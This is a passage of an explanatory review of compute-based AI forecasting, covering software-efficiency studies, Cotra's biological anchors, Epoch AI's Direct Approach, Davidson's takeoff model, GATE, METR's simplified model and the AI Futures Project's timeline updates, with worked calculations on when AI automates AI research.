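where S and C are on a common scale (the paper uses different letters). Better software now helps only until S equals C. If C is 100, raising S from 10 to 100 raises the index from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising S further to 1,000 adds nothing. Capability stalls at C² until the developer gets more compute. Doubling C to 200 would then quadruple the index to 40,000, because the developer could use more of the software it already had.

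In this model, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute (C = 10) can't have an index above 100, however good its software is. That limit is one-hundredth of the leader's maximum, and it applies even if every algorithm is public.

The formula is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. The same appendix gives a reason to doubt that software progress would stall in this way. Researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. The historical record can't show whether this would happen, because the largest developers have never worked for long with a fixed amount of compute.

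Forethought also points out that scale-dependent innovations are harder to notice in small experiments. With today's largest computers, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, but at small scale the transformer's advantage could be hard to distinguish from the effect of better tuning. Developers with little compute can still copy such an innovation once someone publishes it, but they are less likely to discover it themselves, and they gain less from using it.

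### Better data may favour small models

The MIT experiments used the same collection of text to train every model, so they could not measure gains from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured these gains separately by combining model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same period. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

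Again, the gains did not multiply. Together they came to 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 12.0x and 3.7x would give about 44x. The yearly rate is well below the usual estimate of 3x, as one would expect if some gains appear only at larger scale. But the experiment also left out synthetic data and better tokenisers, which split text into tokens, and its results depend on which recipe and text collection represent each year.

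This is better news for developers with little compute, since anyone can download the public collections. Patel and Han also think that careful filtering may matter less for large models, because they have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without much harm. Forethought cites a study with a stronger result, that filtering helps at small scale but a developer with enough compute does best without it.

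Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, may favour large models. Forethought argues that a small model may succeed too rarely to learn much, and cites evidence that small models stop improving at a lower level. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, but nobody has published a curve showing how the gain from it changes with compute. So results from pre-training alone can't show how evenly the gains of the last two years have spread.

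### Evidence from released models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked at models that developers had actually released. They collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, and used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their regression is

ln(y/(1 − y)) = a + 0.79 log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

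where y is the score as a fraction. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. The period term captures progress shared by all developers, and the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce". To convert an effect into a compute multiplier, they divide it by 0.79 and raise ten to that power. The shared effect between the first and last periods was 0.69, which gives about 7.5x.

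Compute explains 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models, developer advantages explain 14%, and shared progress explains about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Fine-tuning probably accounts for some of that 47%, since many of the models are variants of the same base models.

DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times more efficiently than small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times more efficiently. These advantages can come partly from private datasets and distillation. Microsoft's high figure may partly reflect the synthetic text used to train its Phi models. Efficiency also varies within companies. After accounting for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th.

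Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the top models of the first and last periods, compute added 2.9 to the log-odds, shared progress added 0.7, developer advantage added 0.3, and model-specific effects subtracted 1.3. If this is right, a developer without a lot of compute has little chance of reaching the frontier through better methods alone.

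But the compute figures behind this result are doubtful. The study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, eight times Epoch AI's figure for the largest training run it knows of. When the researchers left out such estimates, the top model was DeepSeek-V3, and compute still contributed more than shared progress (1.5 against 0.7). However, their figure for DeepSeek-V3 appears to count all 671 billion of its parameters, although this mixture-of-experts model uses only about 37 billion for each token. Counting only the parameters used for each token would reduce its training compute from about 6 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the same slope, compute's contribution would fall to about 0.5, less than that of shared progress.

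The study offers only weak evidence on whether efficiency gains depend on scale. Its main regression assumes that they don't, and a test for a change in the effect of compute over time found no significant difference. That test couldn't detect the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, because the data start in late 2022, long after developers had switched. The researchers also split 122 models from major developers into two halves of 61 by training compute and applied their conversion to each. They found shared progress of about 1.7x for the smaller models and 50x for the larger ones. This fits the MIT experiments, but the samples are small and the estimates are very imprecise.

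Below the frontier, developers with little compute have gained a lot. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period, with shared progress and developer advantages contributing about equally. Including smaller developers raises the reduction to nearly 8,000-fold, though the researchers haven't published the analysis behind this figure. Some of the reduction probably comes from distillation, which still depends on someone else's large training run.

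## How do forecasting models turn effective compute into a date?

A forecaster first estimates the requirement, meaning the effective compute needed to train an AI system that can do a specified kind of work. The forecaster then projects the supply, meaning the effective compute of the largest training run in each future year. The forecast date is the first year in which the supply exceeds the requirement.

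If supply grows by a constant factor g each year, the wait is

years = log₁₀(R / E₀) / log₁₀(g)

where R is the requirement and E₀ is the effective compute of today's largest run. Both need the same base year, or the forecaster will count some software progress twice or leave it out. Suppose that E₀ is 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and R is 10³² FLOP, both relative to 2026 methods. Supply then has to grow by six orders of magnitude. That takes six years if it grows tenfold a year, and about 15 years if it grows 2.5x a year.

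| Requirement (FLOP) | Date if supply grows 10x a year | Date if supply grows 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 2031 | 2039 |
| 10³² | 2032 | 2041 |
| 10³³ | 2033 | 2044 |

A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by one year under fast growth and by two and a half years under slow growth. Choosing the wrong growth rate moves the date by nine years in the middle row. Growth will probably slow, because spending can't outpace the economy forever. If supply grew tenfold a year until 2030 and 2.5x a year after that, it would reach 10³² FLOP in 2035, and a tenfold higher requirement would again add two and a half years. An error in the requirement therefore moves the date more if supply reaches the requirement after growth slows.

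Forecasters are usually unsure about R by many orders of magnitude, so they give it a probability distribution. The chance that the system arrives by a given year is then the chance that R is below that year's supply.

### Requirements based on the brain

For decades, people have predicted when advanced AI will arrive by comparing computers with brains. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared their speeds. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that he predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), the researcher Ajeya Cotra instead asked how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI", which she defined as AI that could raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%.

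Cotra used six hypotheses, or anchors, for the requirement. The lowest is the computation that a human brain performs while a person grows up, and the highest is the computation that all animals performed over the course of evolution. Several others assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain, but differ in how long the network runs on each piece of training data. Increasing that time from ten seconds to a month raises the requirement by about five orders of magnitude. Cotra put 90% of her probability on the six anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she left the other 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low.

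Her supply forecast multiplies three quantities, each of which grows exponentially and then levels off. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes her assumptions about hardware and software, and *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* describes her projection for spending.

| Component | Cotra's assumption |
|---|---|
| Hardware | FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold gain by 2100 |
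| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, doubling about every two years until 2040, then slowing towards 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| Software efficiency | doubles every two to three years, up to a total gain of between 10x and 100,000x |

The median date in Cotra's framework was about 2050. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) shows how that date depends on the compute requirement. Measured with 2020 methods, a requirement of 10³³ FLOP gives 2043, 10³⁶ FLOP gives 2050 and 10³⁹ FLOP gives 2062. The second thousandfold increase adds more years than the first because the supply of effective compute grows more slowly by then.

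The obvious objection is that brains may tell us very little about what it takes to train an AI system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that averaging several guesses about a process nobody understands doesn't produce a good estimate. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* extends his argument to the evolution anchor, where nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation. That figure stayed in the average even though it seems meaningless, since the brains of individual worms presumably had no bearing on how humans evolved. Rough estimates work well when each input is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel. With five such inputs the typical overall error is less than fivefold, but this doesn't hold if one of the inputs measures the wrong thing.

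Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, replies that the extreme anchors cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. This is a decent defence of the number, but it gives no independent reason to trust the remaining anchor. Some of Cotra's conclusions need less precision. Cold Takes notes that, at the rates of progress she assumed, even the requirements near the top of her range would probably become affordable this century.

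Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make the calculation obsolete. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence* describes reasoning models as a partial example, since they improved capability without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute between generations. A commenter replied that the extra inference compute soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace much of the growth in training compute. Astral Codex Ten accepts that reasoning models changed the trend, but not that they are the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind.

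### A requirement based on scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) estimates how much compute a language model would need before its writing, on a task such as a scientific paper, was indistinguishable from a human expert's. This doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power. The idea is that AI able to produce such writing cheaply could automate much of science, and so change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

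The starting point is a scaling law with separate terms for parameters and data:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and L₀ the loss that no model can avoid. L − L₀ measures how far the model's text departs from human text, per token. A perfect statistical judge trying to tell the two apart gathers evidence at this rate, so halving L − L₀ doubles the amount of text the judge has to read. Epoch AI guesses that human judges need about 53 times as many tokens, and calls this perhaps the most subjective number in its forecasting model.

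Suppose a model has to fool a human expert for 21,000 tokens, around the middle of Epoch AI's range of 2,000 to 222,000. A perfect judge would need only about 400 tokens to tell the same model from a human. If the judge decides once the odds reach ten to one, L − L₀ has to fall to about 0.006. With Epoch AI's central values for the constants and six operations per parameter per token, the smallest training run that achieves this takes about 10³⁴ FLOP. That is about ten orders of magnitude more than Chinchilla's training run, so the calculation extends the scaling law far beyond the data used to fit it.

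Epoch AI treats such figures as a soft upper bound, because developers may find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text. It therefore multiplies each figure's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, on a log scale, by 5/7, a factor chosen by judgement. This lowers a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP to about 10^31.4, a cut of more than two orders of magnitude, or more than two years if supply grows tenfold a year.

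On the supply side, the model starts with a training run that costs $61 million in 2023. At 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, this buys about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the estimate for GPT-4. The estimate of software progress starts from the 2.5x a year that Epoch AI measured in computer vision, adjusted for the difference between vision and transformative systems. Spending grows until it approaches a limit set as a share of the world economy. The text has spending growing 146–246% a year, but the technical appendix still uses the older range of 34–91%, so anyone who reruns the model from the appendix may get a later date.

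The median date for transformative AI is 2029, with a 10% chance that it arrives by 2025 and a 10% chance that it takes until 2084 or later. The late dates come largely from simulations in which spending or software reaches its limit before the supply of effective compute reaches the requirement. Epoch AI says that these dates illustrate what happens if current trends continue and aren't its overall view.

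### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra and the Direct Approach used projections of spending and research progress as inputs, so AI systems had no effect on either before the target was reached. In Davidson's model, weaker systems attract investment and speed up research along the way. He mainly asked how long it would take to go from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, which he calls AGI. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. A task counts as one AI can do only if businesses would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

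The size of this gap in effective compute is a crucial input. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, but the evidence is weak and conflicting.

- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which implies about five orders of magnitude.
- Among humans, a 10% larger brain goes with about five more IQ points. Extrapolated to a brain ten times larger, that is about 120 points, which he thinks would be enough. Depending on how brain size translates into training compute, the gap would be one or two orders of magnitude.
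- If short tasks are enough for 20% automation but full automation requires training on tasks that take months, the gap could exceed five orders of magnitude.

Davidson admits that the extrapolation from brains is heroic and treats anything from one to eight orders of magnitude as plausible. He also considers the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. So the figure of four orders of magnitude is a compromise between conflicting arguments, and changing it greatly affects the results.

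The model converts a gap into a length of time by projecting the same three quantities as Cotra's: software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending on the largest run. In a simple version without AI automation, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by 0.4 once developers can't devote a larger share of the world's AI chips to a single run. At those rates, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years. The full model includes further delays and bottlenecks, which raise this to 12 years. Letting AI contribute to research and the wider economy cuts it to five.

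AI progress raises investment in two ways. First, the model assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's potential when it can do about 6% of tasks. Spending on the largest training run then roughly triples each year, mostly because developers use a larger share of existing chips for it, until that share reaches a limit. Growth in hardware research investment also rises, from about 4% a year to 17%. Second, automation raises GDP, and training spending is a share of GDP, so if economic growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, growth in training spending also rises by four percentage points.

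*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Epoch AI coded the model and ran it with 10,000 sets of randomly drawn inputs. The median time from 20% to 100% automation was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median time was shorter than in the best-guess run partly because Davidson discarded inputs that implied AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks or 5% of research and development. This reduced the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

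The median date for full automation was 2043. Later writers usually quote a date around 2040, which is closer to the result of Davidson's best-guess run when developers can substitute inference compute for some training compute. Cutting the median requirement by five orders of magnitude, from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, brought the median date forward by about ten years, to late 2033.

Counterintuitively, a wider gap brings full automation sooner in the model if the requirement for full automation is held fixed. According to Davidson, this is because a wider gap means a lower requirement for 20% automation, so useful AI arrives earlier and has more time to speed up investment and research.

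More strangely, raising the model's compute requirement for full automation can lower the requirements for the easiest tasks, for no clear reason. The code calculates the requirements below 20% automation from the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100%. For example, the requirement for 5% automation is the requirement for full automation divided by the gap raised to the power 9.5/7. With Davidson's best guesses of 10³⁶ FLOP for full automation and a gap of 10⁴, this gives about 10^30.6 FLOP. If full automation turned out to be a thousand times harder while 20% automation stayed at 10³² FLOP, the gap would become 10⁷. The requirement for 5% automation would then fall to 10^29.5 FLOP, and investors would wake up more than two years earlier.

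Davidson's defence is that if tasks are bunched closely together above 20%, they are probably bunched closely together below it too. He also expects the real relationship to differ from the curve in the code. *Takeoff Speeds Update*, a 2025 revision of the model, found that a smoother curve had little effect on the date of full automation. That is reassuring about the date, but less so about the effect of changing one input while holding the rest fixed, because in practice the inputs may be linked. If a shortage of training data made the last tasks hard to automate, it could widen the gap and also discourage investment, which might delay full automation.

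### Adding the wider economy

Davidson set investors' response by hand, with a jump in growth rates at 6% automation, and acknowledged that the model didn't represent their incentives. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates investment within the model. Its inputs include how quickly compute and algorithms improve, how much effective compute it takes to automate each share of tasks, and how the economy turns labour and capital into output.

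In the model, investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which allows AI to automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and the extra output is divided between consumption and investment. Adjustment costs make sudden increases in investment expensive. Research becomes harder as technology advances, so steady progress needs growing inputs. The model produces a path for investment, growth and automation over time, and users can change the assumptions to see how the path responds.

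*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE reaches AGI in 2034 with its median settings, and notes that GATE takes its compute requirement from the same brain-based method that Cotra used. GATE's more realistic account of investment therefore does not fix its weakest input, the compute requirement. GATE is also least reliable near full automation. In the model, training compute is valuable mainly because it increases the share of automated tasks, so spending on training falls to zero once AI can do all of them. Real developers would presumably keep training better systems.

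### How the forecasts have fared

Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts can now be checked against several years of data. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective finds that both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year, while more recent estimates from Epoch AI imply about 10.7x. *Takeoff Speeds Update* puts the growth rate in Davidson's original settings even lower, at about 2.5x a year, and the recent rate at about 12x.

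Hardware prices and spending were fairly close to the forecasts. Most of the error was in software efficiency, which Cotra expected to rise about 30% a year, whereas the newer estimate is 200%, or a factor of three. On a log scale, this difference accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall in growth. Going from 10²³ FLOP, about what GPT-3 took in 2020, to 10³⁶ FLOP would take until roughly 2043 at the forecast rate of 3.6x a year, but only until roughly 2033 at the newer estimate of 10.7x. Cotra's median was later than 2043 because her growth rates declined over time.

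Her main evidence on software was Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet study, which found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, because researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has built. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other major one. Davidson kept her rate and called it conservative. He noted that most measurements in particular fields showed software efficiency doubling every one to two years, and that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

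The figure of three is only the central estimate from the 2024 study of pre-training by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, but even the bottom of that study's 95% interval is above Cotra's rate of 1.3x a year. So her rate was probably too low, though it's unclear by exactly how much.

The reruns in *Takeoff Speeds Update* show that correcting the growth rates explains only part of the shift to 2030 in the forecast from Davidson's model. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this correction is enough to produce the whole shift.

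| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and software | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The lower requirement is 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. It is based on a guess that AI systems from late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and on Davidson's estimate of a six-order-of-magnitude gap between automating 1% and 100% of them. The size of the gap matters more than the guess about current systems, since replacing 2.5% with 1% would raise the requirement only to about 5 × 10³² FLOP. The update's conservative scenario combines a gap of eight orders of magnitude with 1% automation and slower growth, and reaches full automation around 2035. The central scenario reaches it in 2027–28 and the aggressive one in 2026, and the average across the scenarios is about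 2030.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* likewise reports that updated inputs move the forecast from Davidson's model to the late 2020s or early 2030s. These dates are close to the Direct Approach's 2029 and not far from GATE's 2034. The agreement is weaker evidence for these dates than it looks, because the models share a structure and rely heavily on Epoch AI's estimates of past growth.

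Cotra's range was also too narrow. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters' current medians. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, had objected that the model should have used distributions instead of single values for inputs such as the growth of software efficiency. A wide range of software growth rates would have made early dates more likely, even with the same central estimate. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

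It is too early to call the original 2050 forecast wrong, because it was for AI that could make the world economy grow by 20–30% a year. Many of the newer dates are for AI that could do all cognitive tasks, which might take years to produce that much growth, or might never do so. The AI Futures Project thinks forecasting from compute has worked surprisingly well over the decades, but it has replaced the brain-based requirement with one extrapolated from the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, because it considers this better evidence of how much effective compute is still needed.

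## What do the models predict when AI speeds up its own development?

The newest forecasting models centre on a feedback loop. More effective compute lets developers train AI systems that do more of the AI research, which raises software efficiency and so increases effective compute further. Davidson's model and GATE also include a version of this loop, but the newest models start from what AI systems can already do inside AI companies, where they now write most of the code.

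Automation gives a developer more research labour, but each further improvement in software tends to be harder to find than the last. The models differ mainly in the relative strength of these two effects and in how much a shortage of chips slows research.

### A model with eight parameters

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* is the easiest of these models to follow. Thomas Kwa published it in February 2026 as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. It forecasts what share of AI research and development tasks AI can do, using two equations:

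S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × [ln(C × S) − ln H])

- S is software efficiency, and S′ is how fast it is rising.
- C is compute. It appears twice, as an input to research and as part of effective compute, C × S.
- L is the amount of human research labour.
- f is the share of tasks that AI has automated.
- α and ζ are how strongly research output responds to labour and to compute.
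- β is how quickly improvements get harder to find.
- H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks.
- v is how quickly automation increases with effective compute.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

Research output is the product of the first two terms in the first equation. People work only on tasks that AI can't do, so each remaining task gets L/(1 − f) of human labour. If AI does 90% of the tasks and takes almost no time over them, people can put ten times as much work into each of the others. Research output can't rise more than tenfold until AI takes over more tasks, because the model doesn't let extra work on one task make up for too little work on another.

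### One run by hand

Suppose AI could do 40% of the tasks in January 2026, which is within Kwa's range of 25–50%. Suppose also that compute and software efficiency keep growing at Kwa's starting rates of 2.6x and 5x a year. Effective compute then grows 13x a year.

The second equation is easiest to solve using log-odds, ln(f/(1 − f)). Going from 40% to 99% automation raises the log-odds from −0.41 to 4.60, an increase of 5.0. Each one-unit increase requires the natural logarithm of effective compute to rise by 1/v. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, a range with a midpoint of 2.85.

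Rise needed: 5.0 × 2.85 = 14.25, or about 1.5 million times more effective compute

Growth per year: ln 13 = 2.565

Time: 14.25 / 2.565 ≈ 5.6 years

| January | Tasks automated | Human labour per remaining task, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40% | 1.7x |
| 2027 | 62% | 2.6x |
| 2028 | 80% | 5x |
| 2029 | 91% | 11x |
| 2030 | 96% | 25x |
| 2031 | 98.4% | 61x |

Automation reaches 99% in mid-2031. The wait would be 2.9 years if 1/v is at the bottom of Kwa's range and 8.2 years if it is at the top.

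### What the full model adds

The hand calculation holds growth rates fixed, so it has no feedback. In the full model, software progress speeds up with automation and slows down as ideas get harder to find. The growth rates of the inputs also change. Kwa assumes that human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year, while compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then about 2x, gradually slowing to 1.25x by 2058.

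With mid-range values, the feedback is weak. Going from 40% to 99% automation multiplies the human labour on each remaining task by 60, but α is only about 0.21 in the middle of Kwa's ranges, so research output rises just 2.4x. With β at 0.65, research output has to grow 2.8x a year to keep software efficiency growing 5x a year. Staff, compute and automation together increase research output only about 2.4x to 2.7x a year until 2029, and about 1.9x a year after that. Software progress therefore slows, and 99% automation arrives later than in the hand calculation.

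Kwa ran the model many times with parameters drawn at random from his ranges. His note gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in the introduction and mid-2032 in the list of findings. He doesn't put much weight on the exact date. In most runs, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

Kwa believes any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In his sensitivity tests, the median date stays at 2034 even with β at 0.9, and moves into 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6. He also made some conservative choices, such as never letting automation reach 100%.

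This is still too confident. The tests vary the parameters within ranges that Kwa calls educated guesses, and they fix the starting rate of software progress at 5x a year, although estimates of that rate vary enormously. At 2x a year, the hand calculation gives 8.6 years instead of 5.6, unless slower software progress also means that automation needs less effective compute. Testing the model on past data probably isn't feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

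### The AI Futures Model

The model that Kwa simplified comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) divides progress into three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a developer's entire coding staff. The second ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which makes the human researchers obsolete too. In the third, AI systems improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence.

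The forecasters use METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. They first guess what horizon it would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, originally chose an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled human three years. The forecasters then estimate how horizons lengthen with effective compute and extend that relationship to the required horizon. The rest of the model projects when a developer will have that much effective compute. METR's simpler method extrapolates horizons by date, which in effect assumes that the inputs to AI progress will keep growing as they have.

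How to extend the trend is a major point of dispute. If AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, horizons must become infinite at some finite date. The forecasters therefore prefer a curve on which each doubling takes less effective compute than the last. Suppose a horizon grows from four hours to about 2,000 hours, a working year, which takes nine doublings. If each doubling takes five months, the growth takes 45 months. If the first takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the growth takes 31 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 50.

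Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder moved five years later, to 2034, when he assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of time and left everything else unchanged. The same assumption gave 2030 with the faster doubling time seen in recent models, about four months. According to METR's note, changing only the parameter for how the doubling time changes could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa left time horizons out of his model because of this sensitivity.

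Automated coders can speed up research only so far, because a developer has a limited number of chips for running experiments. The model therefore treats experiment compute as a separate input. As coding gets faster, experiments become the bottleneck, and further gains in coding speed up research less.

Better judgement can partly offset this limit, because researchers who have it learn more from the same chips. The model includes this judgement as a separate measure called "research taste", which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The forecasters estimate that the best researchers at a leading developer get about four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher.

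With median settings, improving taste couldn't keep accelerating progress without further gains in coding or compute, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of simulations, the doublings got faster. This uncertainty largely explains why the model's third stage can last months or stall until the developer gets more chips.

### From AI 2027 to the 2026 updates

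The group's earlier model supported *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were later. With median settings and accelerating horizons, the earlier model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, in January 2027. The December 2025 model moved this date to December 2031.

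About two of the five years came from modelling a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. In the earlier model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software progress in effect stayed twice as fast forever, which ignores diminishing returns. A bug also made the model overstate how much intermediate AI systems would help. Including experiment compute, projecting slower growth in compute and staff, and updating other estimates each added roughly another year. Most of the change therefore came from better modelling, and less of it from new evidence about AI.

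The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newly tested models had continued the fast trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He based that change on his judgement of one model, which shows how uncertain the requirement is.

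In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two alternatives to time horizons. One uses the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

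Uplift is easier than a time horizon to connect to an automated coder, but it is hard to measure. In surveys, Anthropic's employees reported that uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, while METR found only 1.04x to 1.2x in a study and warned that its figures were probably too low. Starting from 1.04x, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the settings for all three, and they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The August version also simulates the training run needed to put software improvements into a new model, which makes very fast progress less likely.

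The largest change came on 10 November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3x to 3x). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone speeds up progress about 1.7x. That speedup is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August the group had judged that overall progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

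All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of this before 2029. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, agrees with moving the forecast earlier but puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

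### When does progress keep accelerating?

Even if AI makes research twice as fast, progress may slow later as ideas get harder to find. The usual way to compare these two effects is the returns parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI has automated all AI research and a developer has a fixed number of chips. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of automated researchers those chips can run. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research doubles software efficiency twice, so the developer has four times as many researchers. The next doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work, but with four times as many researchers it takes half as long. If r is 0.5, the number of researchers grows only by a factor of 1.4, and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes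 the same time, so growth is steady.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive the same threshold from a growth equation,

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × W^λ

where W is research labour and λ is how strongly progress responds to it. Under full automation, W is proportional to S, so the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to S^(λ − β). That rate rises over time if λ is greater than β. Since r = λ/β, this is the same as r being greater than 1.

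Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated in 2025 that r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling of cumulative research takes about 13% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, but about 52% more if r is 0.4. Tadepalli compares this estimate with those of Ege Erdil and colleagues, and of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
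| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results across three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, so work that would take a year at today's pace takes five weeks. If software efficiency now rises only 3x a year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months, and progress becomes ten times faster after about two and a half years.

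These estimates of r come from years when compute was growing quickly. If some software gains only work at large scale, as the move to transformers seems to, r would be lower with a fixed number of chips. Ho and Whitfill also measure research effort by counting authors of published papers, which is a rough proxy. But most estimates leave out post-training, so they could be too low. r must eventually fall below 1 because software efficiency has physical limits.

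### Automation and efficiency both matter

The calculation with r assumes full automation, but Tadepalli's October 2026 paper lets the automated share approach 100% without reaching it. With fixed chips and staff, progress then keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold. The efficiency condition requires each doubling of cumulative research to at least double the number of automated researchers the chips can run. The capability condition requires each doubling to also at least double the amount of research that people could support if AI labour were unlimited, which depends on how quickly AI takes over their remaining tasks.

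If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips are split among more tasks, so each task gets less AI labour.

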